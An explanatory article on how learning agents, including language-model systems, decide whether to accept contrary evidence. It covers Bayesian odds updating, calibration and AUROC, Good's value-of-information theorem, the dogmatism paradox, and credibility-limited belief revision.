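# Accepting or rejecting new evidence using self-estimated accuracy in learning agents

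## What does it mean for a learner to accept or reject evidence?

A learning agent is any person, animal or program that changes what it believes or does in response to what it observes. Some of the information it receives is false, because sensors fail, witnesses misremember and web pages go out of date. The agent therefore needs a rule for whether, or how strongly, new information should change it. This rule is called an evidence gate, or gate. Many gates compare the new information with the agent's self-estimated accuracy, which is its estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right. Researchers also call this estimate confidence. Researchers in probability theory, logic and psychology have long studied the problem. It is now a practical problem for large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, because they read documents, take corrections from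 users and keep notes between conversations.

### One disagreement, worked in odds

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and then a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts it. How sure should the agent be now?

Bayes' rule is the standard rule of probability theory for revising a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

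$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The source contradicts a right answer only by making a mistake, which has probability 0.2, and contradicts a wrong answer by being correct, which has probability 0.8. The ratio is therefore 1/4, so the odds fall from 9 to 9/4 and the credence falls to 0.69. If a second, independent source of the same quality also contradicts the agent, the odds fall to 9/16 and the credence to 0.36, so the agent should now favour the other answer.

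Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 questions on which the agent is 90% sure, it is right on 900 and wrong on 100. Two such sources both contradict it on 36 of the 900 (a fifth of a fifth) and on 64 of the 100. The agent is therefore right in 36 of the 100 cases where both sources contradict it.

Two sources are independent if, whatever the truth is, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the second source merely copied the first, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence stays at 0.69. *CauProphet* (2026) describes a software agent that builds up beliefs about cause and effect. To avoid such double counting, each episode of the agent's experience contributes at most one claim about a given causal relation.

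An agent that rejects each contrary report because it considers itself more reliable than the source stays at 0.90 however many reports it receives. For an agent with accuracy $c$ and a source with reliability $r$, one contrary report changes the odds that the agent is right to $c(1-r)/((1-c)r)$, which is below 1 only if $r$ is greater than $c$. Comparing 0.90 with 0.80 therefore picks the better answer when there is only one report. But the agent is wrong to discard the drop from 0.90 to 0.69, because it then evaluates the second report starting from 0.90 again.

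An agent can also accept a report without accepting its content. The Bayesian agent fully accepts that the source said "no" but still assigns a probability of 0.69 to "yes". Whether an ideal reasoner could ever do better by ignoring the two reports is a separate question about the value of information.

### Hard and soft gates

A hard gate accepts an item whole or discards it. A soft gate gives it a weight. One way to write the weight is as an exponent $\lambda$ on the likelihood ratio:

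$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\lambda}$$

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of human-AI interaction, includes an evidence weight of this kind among its candidate models of belief change. A weight of 1 gives the full Bayesian update, a weight below 1 makes all evidence count for less, and a weight of 0 makes it count for nothing. The credences below are for the 90% agent and a run of independent 80% sources.

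| Contrary reports | Full weight (λ = 1) | Half weight (λ = 0.5) | Rejected (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The half-weight agent needs four reports to get where it should have been after two, but it does get there.

The weight an agent gives a report implies an accuracy for the source. The likelihood ratio of 1/4 already accounts for the source being wrong one time in five. Halving the weight changes the ratio to 1/2, which is correct for a source that is right two times in three. A weight of 0 gives a ratio of 1, which is correct for a source that tosses a coin. An agent that discards a report from an 80% accurate source therefore updates as it would for a coin toss, regardless of how accurate it would say the source is.

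Another model in *The Belief Update Gate* gives less weight only to evidence that conflicts with the current belief, which is closer to what a confident agent tends to do. As a result, evenly balanced evidence can make the agent more confident. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and one agrees with the agent while the other contradicts it. The two reports should cancel. But if the agreeing report counts at full weight (×4) and the contrary one at half weight (×1/2), the agent's odds double from 9 to 18, and its confidence rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

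Working systems often set weights in coarse steps. The agent in *CauProphet* gives evidence a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high confidence. Its prior hypotheses start with log-odds of 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 at the same three levels. If those are natural logarithms, the highest corresponds to a credence of about 0.78, so no hypothesis starts out as entrenched as the 90% agent's.

### Three places a gate can sit

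A gate can protect the agent's current beliefs, meaning the answer it would give if asked now. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting program with an explicit belief state, which holds a probability for the event, a separate confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. The program rewrites this state each time a search finds something new. A wrong decision about what to accept here does fairly little harm, since later evidence can reverse it, provided the gate lets that evidence in.

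The second place for the gate is in front of the trained parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Here the gate chooses which examples the network learns from. In pseudo-labelling, a common case, the model predicts a label for an unlabelled example and then trains on that label as if someone had supplied it, often only when its confidence is above some threshold. Mistakes here are harder to undo because a bad example leaves no single entry to delete and may affect answers to many other questions. It also changes the network that produces the confidence estimates, and therefore the gate itself.

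The third place is a stored memory, a file of notes that the agent consults in later sessions. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hard gate for this memory. The system scores each candidate memory between 0 and 1 on five features: future usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. It admits the candidate if the weighted sum of these scores reaches a threshold learned from labelled examples. If a candidate conflicts with an existing memory, the system keeps the higher-scoring version and merges the two. The gate was permissive on held-out test data. It admitted 97% of the memories labelled as worth keeping, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping. It still did better overall than the four alternatives it was compared with.

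The second feature, which Zhang and colleagues call "confidence", measures how much the candidate's wording overlaps with earlier turns of the conversation, not the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Removing this feature lowered the combined score for precision and recall only slightly, from 0.583 to 0.568, whereas removing the type of content lowered the score to 0.476.

A single keep-or-discard decision may also be too coarse for memory. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) considers an agent that has a note of a user's past experience with bitcoin when the user asks what to invest in. The note is good evidence about the user's background but poor evidence that bitcoin is a suitable investment today. Discarding it would lose that background, while admitting it without comment could lead to a bad recommendation. The proposed gate sorts notes into six categories, five for permitted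 uses and one for refusal.

### Two estimates that are easy to confuse

The worked example used the agent's accuracy (0.90) and the source's reliability (0.80). *Wavering Oracles* (2026), on how language models revise their answers, recommends that a workflow estimate the two separately and revise when the alternative has more support than the current claim after the new evidence is counted. Under that rule, the agent keeps its answer after one contrary report (0.69 for its answer against 0.31 for the alternative) and changes it after two (0.36 against 0.64).

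The agent's response to evidence will be off if it misjudges either its own accuracy or the source's reliability. Suppose the agent is right only 60% of the time when it feels 90% sure. Its starting odds should have been 1.5, and one contrary report should have lowered them to 0.27, enough to change its answer. Now suppose the agent judges its own accuracy correctly, but the source is reliable only 55% of the time. One report should then have lowered its confidence only from 90% to 88%, so it would have lost very little by ignoring the report. An observer who sees only that the agent kept its answer cannot tell whether it overestimated its own accuracy or doubted the source.

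### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate of one's own accuracy can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers at that confidence. For example, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An estimate can be well calibrated without discriminating well, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, and the reverse is also possible.

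The table shows ten answers, six right and four wrong, with the confidence that two different learners attach to them.

| Answer | Outcome | Flat learner | Inflated learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |
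| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The flat learner is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, in which a model always gives its average accuracy as its confidence. The inflated learner is a rougher version of an example in Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014), where a subject who is right 60% of the time rates every correct answer at 90% and every error at 80%. Her ratings are far too high, but they distinguish her correct answers from her errors.

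The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The flat learner's answers all fall in one bin, which has no gap, so its ECE is 0. The inflated learner has six answers at 0.90, of which five are right (a gap of 0.07), and four at 0.80, of which one is right (a gap of 0.55). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.26. ECE depends partly on how answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

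For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC; the letters ROC stand for "receiver operating characteristic"). Pick a confidence threshold and note the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. Plot the first share against the second for every possible threshold, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Each point on the curve is a hard gate that the learner could adopt. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the area as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. With confidences $s_i^+$ for the $n_+$ right answers and $s_j^-$ for the $n_-$ wrong ones:

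$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Bigr)$$

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) omits the second term of the formula, which is necessary when there are ties. The flat learner ties on all 24 pairs, so it should score 0.5, the value for pure chance, but without the second term it would score 0. The inflated learner wins 15 pairs, ties 8 and loses 1, so it scores 19/24, or 0.79.

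Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for that reason, since the confidences that language models state are often on the wrong scale. But the scale matters when a learner compares its confidence with a source's reliability. Suppose both learners keep an answer only when their confidence in it exceeds the source's reliability, and otherwise adopt the source's answer. With an 80% source, the flat learner always defers and can expect 8 right answers out of 10. The inflated learner keeps its six answers at 0.90, defers on the other four, and can expect 8.2. With a 70% source, the flat learner still always defers and can expect 7. The inflated learner keeps all its own answers and gets 6, which is worse than the source alone. If its confidence in the four answers at 0.80 had been corrected to 0.25,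 it would have deferred on them and could have expected 7.8.

Relabelling the numbers would fix the inflated learner but cannot help the flat one. The inflated pattern also seems more relevant to current systems, because *Know When You're Wrong* found strong discrimination together with high calibration error in several open language models. AUROC also calls for some caution. Fleming and Lau point out that it tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the learner gets no better at judging itself.

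### An early attempt to compute self-confidence

The agent still needs a way to calculate this number. One early proposal, from 2002, was to use the variance of the agent's own estimates. In *Datasize-Based Confidence Measure for a Learning Agent*, Jamroga simulated a banking program that makes offers to customers who may accept, cheat or skip. The program keeps a running profile of each customer and a pessimistic default model that assumes every customer cheats. It weights the profile by its confidence $C$ and the default by $1-C$, where $C$ is high once the profile's estimated frequencies can no longer vary much. Combining the models this way earned more than using either alone. Wang's much cruder confidence formula, $N/(N+1)$ for $N$ observations, did about as well.

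Both measures track how much data the agent has, not whether the data still describe the customer. *A Confidence Measure for Learning Probabilistic Knowledge in a Dynamic Environment* had developed the variance idea. Jamroga's follow-up, *Confidence Measure for a Learning Agent*, reports "rather negative results" for it and turns to a measure based on how badly the profile predicts each new response. In one of the new simulations, the customers changed their behaviour every 30 rounds. Wang's formula gives a confidence of 0.97 after 30 observations, and that confidence kept rising after the change just as it had before.

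## Should an ideal reasoner ever refuse evidence?

An ideal reasoner here is an agent that revises its credences by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Most good reasons for refusing evidence come from cases where one of the proof's assumptions fails.

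### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent can choose an act $a$ now, or first observe one of several possible results $e$ and then choose. Write $u(a,h)$ for the utility of act $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. Exactly one result must occur, so $P(h)$ is the sum of $P(h,e)$ over the results, and the expected utility of choosing now is

$$\max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h) = \max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

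If the agent observes first, it picks the best act for each result. The expected utility of doing that is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,u(a,h) = \sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

The right-hand sides differ only in whether the agent maximizes before or after it knows the result. Picking the best act for each result cannot be worse than picking one act for all results, so observing first is at least as good. It is strictly better unless some single act is best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government setting taxes, which can do no worse by choosing the best rules for each state separately than by choosing one set for the whole country.

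Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Others had reached much the same answer earlier. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage published one in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

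The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The evidence is free, which rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money.
- Looking does not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The agent's choice of act does not change the probabilities of the hypotheses. This can fail in games against other players, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, and extra information can then do harm.
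- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.
- The possible results do not overlap, and the agent can tell which one occurred.
- The agent has a single, well-behaved probability for each hypothesis.

With a gate, the agent has usually already received the report and only has to decide whether to use it, rather than whether to collect it. Torsell explains that Good addressed this case by treating the evidence an agent already holds as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. The theorem then applies to using evidence as well as collecting it, provided that consulting the record uses practically no resources.

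### What one report is worth, and what two are worth

If a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0, the agent's expected utility equals its expected accuracy, the probability that its final answer is right. We can apply this to the earlier example of the 90% agent and the 80% source.

The source will agree with the agent with probability 0.74, which would raise the agent's credence in its answer from 0.90 to 0.97. It will disagree with probability 0.26, which would lower that credence to 0.69. The agent keeps its answer in both cases, so a single report does not improve its expected accuracy, which stays at 0.90.

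With two independent reports there are three cases:

| The two reports | Agent's answer right | Agent's answer wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the agent | 0.576 | 0.004 | keep |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 0.288 | 0.032 | keep |
| Both disagree | 0.036 | 0.064 | switch |

The agent is right with probability 0.576 + 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.928. The gain of 0.028 comes entirely from the last row, and an agent loses this gain if it rejects each report because its own accuracy is higher than the source's.

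### The cost of overconfidence

Now suppose the agent believes it is right 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. It keeps its answer after one contrary report, so it scores 0.70. If it had known its true accuracy, it would have followed the source and scored 0.80.

With two reports its overconfidence does no damage. A 90% agent and a 70% agent should both switch only when both reports disagree with them, so the overconfident agent is already using the best rule and scores 0.864. But the problem comes back with a third report:

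| Independent reports | Right 90%, believes 90% | Right 70%, believes 70% | Right 70%, believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.928 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.848 |

The overconfident agent does worse with three reports than with two. When two reports disagree with it and one agrees, it keeps its own answer, but an agent that is right 70% of the time should side with the majority.

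This is compatible with Good's theorem, which concerns what the agent expects by its own credences. The overconfident agent expects to score 0.944 with three reports. Hosiasson had already distinguished expected gains from actual gains in 1931. According to Torsell, she argued that more evidence brings larger actual gains if the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies. In her other argument, which dropped that condition, she claimed only that the bettor's expected gains are at least as large with more evidence as without it.

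Even so, overconfidence is a poor reason to reject evidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time stays at that accuracy if it rejects all three reports, while the overconfident agent reaches 84.8% by updating on them.

### Counting the prior twice

Bayes' rule already accounts for the agent's confidence through the prior odds (the odds before the report). An undecided agent that heard the source say "no" would drop to a credence of 0.20 in "yes". The agent that started at 0.90 would drop only to 0.69, because its prior odds were 9 to 1. If it also gives the report less weight because it is confident, it counts those odds twice.

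The reasoning behind this mistake is tempting. The agent thinks: "I am 90% sure, so the source is probably wrong this time." That is true, since the probability that the source has made a mistake, given that it disagreed, is 0.69. But this number is the output of the calculation. Suppose the agent feeds it back in and treats the source as only 31% reliable on this occasion. The likelihood ratio changes from 1/4 to 0.69/0.31, which is 9/4, and

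$$\text{odds after} = 9 \times \tfrac{9}{4} = 9 \times 9 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 20.25.$$

The agent's credence has gone up from 0.90 to 0.95 because a fairly reliable source disagreed with it.

Few agents will make the mistake in such an extreme form. A milder version is to halve the weight of the report solely because of confidence. The odds then fall to 4.5 instead of 2.25, and no evidence supports the extra factor of 2.

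An agent can legitimately discount a report for other reasons, for example because the source has a poor record or copied someone else. If the agent is unsure how reliable a source is, it can also revise its opinion of the source after a disagreement, but that revision applies to the source's next report. It should weigh the current report by the reliability it expected beforehand. If the source errs equally often in both directions, the agent can check whether it would have given the report the same weight if the report had agreed with its own belief.

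Scientists face a version of this problem when they remove outliers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher, who measured the elementary electric charge with tiny droplets and discounted some whose values were too far from the plausible range. The philosopher Rachel Fraser sees a vicious circle here. A defender can compare the data to a jigsaw puzzle with stray pieces from another box, where it is reasonable to put the leftover pieces aside once most of the others fit together. I think this defence works only if the experimenter allows for the selection afterwards. If he discards droplets because they look wrong, the rest will agree with his expectations partly because he chose them, so their agreement deserves less weight than it would in an unselected sample.

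### The dogmatism paradox

Someone who actually knows the answer might seem entitled to reject contrary evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox in a 1972 lecture. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the argument from the published version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person knows that some claim is true.
2. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
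3. So the person knows that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
4. Above all, the person wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So the person should resolve now not to let any future evidence against the claim influence them.

For example, a driver knows that her car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague then reports seeing a tow truck take a car just like hers. By this argument, she should ignore his report and also ignore a phone call from the towing company.

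Gilbert Harman, who brought the paradox into print in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the driver hears the report, she may no longer know that her car is in the lot. If so, she also no longer knows that the report is misleading, and she has no basis for ignoring it.

Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, gives the example of a pill that prevents you from changing your mind. Harman's reply does not explain why you shouldn't take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Harman's reply also does not cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge, although ignoring such evidence is dogmatic too.

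Treating the driver's knowledge as a credence avoids this problem. If that credence leaves even a small chance of error, Good's theorem applies to the decision to take the pill. An agent that is 99% sure gains nothing from three reports by the 80% source, because even three contrary reports would not change its answer. With four reports, its expected accuracy rises from 0.99 to about 0.9925. The expected gain from free reports can be small but is never negative, so resolving in advance to ignore them cannot help. The resolution would not help an agent with a credence of exactly 1 either, because no report with a non-zero probability could change that credence.

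Salow considers this answer an overreaction, since it requires us to accept that almost everything we know might be false. His own solution depends on whether we accept Preservation, the principle that you may keep all your beliefs after a discovery that is consistent with everything you are entitled to believe. If Preservation is true, you cannot believe a claim and also think that you might come across evidence strong enough to overturn it, so the paradox does not arise. If Preservation is false, the argument depends on the rule that you should avoid an option that might turn out worse and won't turn out better. Salow would replace this with a rule to choose the option that is better if the two differ at all. Reading a book affects your belief only if the book contains strong evidence against it, and on that supposition you may no longer be entitled to think the belief true.

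For a learning agent, the most practical objection is that it cannot check whether it knows something. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, argues that a person's attitude to evidence can depend only on what they think they know. In practice, then, an agent following a rule to ignore evidence it knows is misleading will ignore any evidence it is confident is misleading. The harm this does depends on how often its confidence is misplaced.

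### Doubtful evidence as a soft change of credence

Bayes' rule in its usual form requires the agent to be certain of what it observed, even if it is uncertain what the observation shows. The 90% agent was certain that the source said "no". Agents are often less certain, for instance because the line was bad or the scan was blurred.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. The agent works out what its credence would be under each possible observation, and averages the results using its new credences in the observations. For a claim $A$ and an observation $B$ that may or may not have occurred:

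$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid B)\,P_{\text{new}}(B) + P_{\text{old}}(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } B)$$

Suppose that after a crackling phone call the agent is 70% sure the source said "no" and 30% sure it said "yes". A clear "no" would have left the agent at 0.69, and a clear "yes" at 0.97. Its new credence is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.97, or about 0.78. The agent still uses the call, but allows for its doubt about what it heard. The rule assumes that the call changes only the agent's opinion about what the source said, not its opinion about what each message would show.

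The agent can mistakenly count the prior twice here, or leave it out. The 70% has to be the agent's final credence that the source said "no", after accounting for the 26% probability it gave to "no" beforehand. If 70% is instead what the sound alone would suggest to a listener with no expectations, the agent has to combine it with the 26% first. Its credence in "no" is then 45%, and it ends up at 0.85 instead of 0.78.

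Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's theorem still holds for agents that update in this way. Skyrms shows that the form of the update hardly matters, as long as the agent regards the coming change as a genuine learning experience. Roughly, this means that the agent's current credence in a claim, supposing it will end up with a credence of 0.7, should be 0.7. Its current credence must therefore equal the average of the credences it might end up with. The 90% agent satisfies this when it uses every report, since 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.69 is 0.90.

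A gate that accepts agreeing reports and rejects contrary ones violates the condition. The agent's confidence would rise to 0.97 with probability 0.74 and otherwise stay at 0.90, averaging 0.95. The agent can therefore predict, before any report arrives, that the gate will raise its confidence on average without making its answer more accurate.

### When refusal can be rational

Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's conclusion is "clearly false" without the theorem's assumptions. Four kinds of exception matter most for learning agents.

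Cost is the simplest reason to refuse evidence. A single report has no value to the 90% agent, so if only one is available, any cost is a reason to skip it. When two are available, the agent should ask for the second only if the first disagreed with it. After an agreeing report, a second cannot change its answer, but after a contrary one, the second raises its expected accuracy by about 0.11. This policy takes 1.26 reports on average and raises expected accuracy by 0.028, so it is worthwhile as long as each report costs less than about 0.022 of the value of a right answer. Confidence can thus justify not looking for evidence, but disagreement makes further checking more valuable, so a gate that closes on disagreement stops the agent from checking when it has more to gain.

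Limited memory can also justify refusal. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can hurt agents that forget or take signals at face value. Suppose all of an agent's confidence comes from one note by a source that is right 90% of the time, and the agent can store only one note. Saving a new note from the 80% source would overwrite the old one and lower the agent's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80, so the agent should refuse it. Storing its updated credence would be better still, because this takes no more room and preserves what both notes contributed.

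A wrong model of how the data arise can make free evidence harmful. Suppose the second source copies the first, but the agent believes the two are independent. Whenever the first disagrees with the agent, so does the second, and the agent switches. It is then right with probability 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, compared with 0.90 if it had ignored both. Selection causes a similar problem. If someone searches through many newspapers for one that contradicts you and shows you only that one, Salow thinks it reasonable to keep your belief. The report may deserve little or no weight because of how it reached you, not because of how sure you were. An agent with a wrong model usually doesn't know that the model is wrong, and the extra evidence looks helpful by its own credences.

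An agent may also be too uncertain about what the evidence supports to settle on a single probability. Some such agents use a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected result within that range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can make an agent of this kind worse off if the agent has to act on it. If the agent can choose in advance to ignore the information, the value of the information cannot be negative.

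Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example, in which a clock has one hand, 60 positions and no markings, and a glance tells you the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so you will think odd is more likely, although the true position is even. At every odd position, you will make the opposite mistake. You can also buy a bet on odd or on even for 60 cents that pays a dollar if it wins. You would buy neither bet without looking, but after looking you would always buy the losing one, so you should refuse to look.

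The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that you had learned "51, 52 or 53", you could work out that the hand was at 52. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is controversial. The result also depends on how the errors arise. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, consider a clock where your reading is equally likely to be correct, one step too low or one step too high. The best plan there is to spread your credence evenly over the reading and its two neighbours. On that clock the same bets would win two times in three, and looking would earn you about 7 cents on average.

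Isaacs and Russell also describe a case where an agent should discount its own judgement. You are waiting in a café, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be an old friend or a stranger who looks like her. You always feel sure it is your friend when it is, but you also feel sure half the time when it is the stranger. In four such meetings, you would on average feel sure three times and be right in two of those. The best plan is therefore to have a credence of only 2/3 when you seem to recognize her. The debate on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's own judgement is reliable, concerns whether agents should discount their own reasoning in this way more generally.

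## How do logical theories of belief revision let an agent refuse new information?

A Bayesian agent can always adjust its credence in a claim instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Many programs have no credences. A database either contains a record or doesn't, and an agent that stores its beliefs as plain sentences has to decide whether to add a new one. Logicians call this problem belief revision. Their standard theory requires the agent to accept every input, but logicians have also written a large literature on agents that may refuse.

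### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. The agent has a belief set $K$, which contains every sentence it believes and everything that follows logically from those sentences. The agent believes a sentence, believes its negation, or has no opinion, with no degrees of belief. When a new sentence $\alpha$ arrives, the agent revises its belief set to $K * \alpha$.

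A list of rules, called postulates, limits how the agent may do this. The most important are:

- Success: the agent believes the input afterwards.
- Consistency: the new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the input is itself a contradiction.
- Vacuity: if the input doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds the input.
- Inclusion: the agent adds nothing beyond what follows from the input and the old beliefs together.

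The same behaviour can be described more simply using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete account of how things might be, in which every basic statement is either true or false. The agent ranks the worlds by plausibility, with those that fit all its current beliefs at the top. To revise, it finds the most plausible worlds in which the input is true, and then believes whatever holds in all of them. The full set of AGM postulates is equivalent to this procedure. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) calls this equivalence a fundamental result of the theory.

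Suppose an agent is about to walk to a bakery. It believes that the bakery is open and that the baker has not won the lottery. Two statements give four worlds, listed here from most to least plausible:

| World | Bakery | Baker has won the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | no |
| 2 | shut | no |
| 3 | open | yes |
| 4 | shut | yes |

The agent starts in world 1. If a neighbour says the bakery is shut, the most plausible world that fits is world 2, so the agent changes its mind about the bakery and keeps its belief about the lottery. If the neighbour says instead that the baker has won the lottery, the agent moves to world 3.

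### Why critics dropped the success postulate

The AGM agent believes in the lottery win as soon as anyone mentions it. Hansson and colleagues relax the theory because real agents often refuse such claims. Booth, Fermé and colleagues (2012) give two examples in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*. You believe Agathe when she says she is having lunch with her father today, but you don't believe Bruno when he says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II.

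Software also needs to be able to refuse new information. *Credibility-Limited Base Revision* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2020) describes a database of people with a rule that nobody can die before being born. The database should refuse any date of death earlier than the person's date of birth, no matter who enters it.

The success postulate also requires an AGM agent to accept a contradiction if it receives one. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would believe every sentence in its language. An agent that can refuse inputs can stay consistent whatever input it receives.

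### Credibility-limited revision

Hansson and colleagues proposed the best-known alternative. The agent has a set $C$ of credible sentences. It revises normally if the input is in the set and otherwise changes nothing:

$$K \circ \alpha = \begin{cases} K * \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This puts an all-or-nothing filter in front of an ordinary AGM agent. One natural way to choose $C$ is to mark some worlds as credible and count a sentence as credible if it is true in at least one of them. Suppose the agent regards only worlds 1 and 2 as credible. It accepts that the bakery is shut, because this is true in world 2. It rejects the claim that the baker has won the lottery, because this is true only in worlds 3 and 4, and it continues to believe that it is in world 1.

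Several weaker postulates take the place of success:

- Relative success: the agent either believes the input afterwards or keeps exactly the beliefs it had.
- Strict improvement: if the agent would accept a sentence, it would also accept anything that follows from that sentence.
- Disjunctive distribution: if the agent would accept "A or B", it would accept at least one of A and B on its own.
- Strong consistency: the agent's beliefs never contradict each other, whatever the input.

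Hansson and colleagues proved that these postulates, with a few more technical ones, describe exactly the agents whose credible sentences come from a set of credible worlds. They also proved that such an agent behaves as if it were protecting a core of beliefs, refusing any input the core rules out and accepting all others. In the bakery example, the core is the belief that the baker has not won the lottery. The agent treats that belief as a Bayesian treats a credence of 1. As long as the core stays fixed, hearing the same news from ten neighbours has no more effect than hearing it from one.

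Booth and colleagues applied the idea to a simpler setting, in which a single logical formula sums up everything the agent believes. They proved that any agent that satisfies their six postulates behaves as if it had a set of credible worlds and a plausibility ranking of them, although the postulates never mention credible sentences or credible worlds. An observer could work out the set by offering the agent a complete description of each world in turn and noting which descriptions it accepts.

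A separate set may not be necessary. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), refusal follows from how the agent compares worlds. The agent looks for the best worlds in which the input is true, and if the comparison yields none, it ignores the input.

### Accepting part of an input

Suppose the neighbour says, "The bakery is shut, and the baker has won the lottery." This is true only in world 4, so the credibility-limited agent rejects the whole statement and still goes to the bakery, which may well be shut. It would have accepted that the bakery was shut if the neighbour had said only that.

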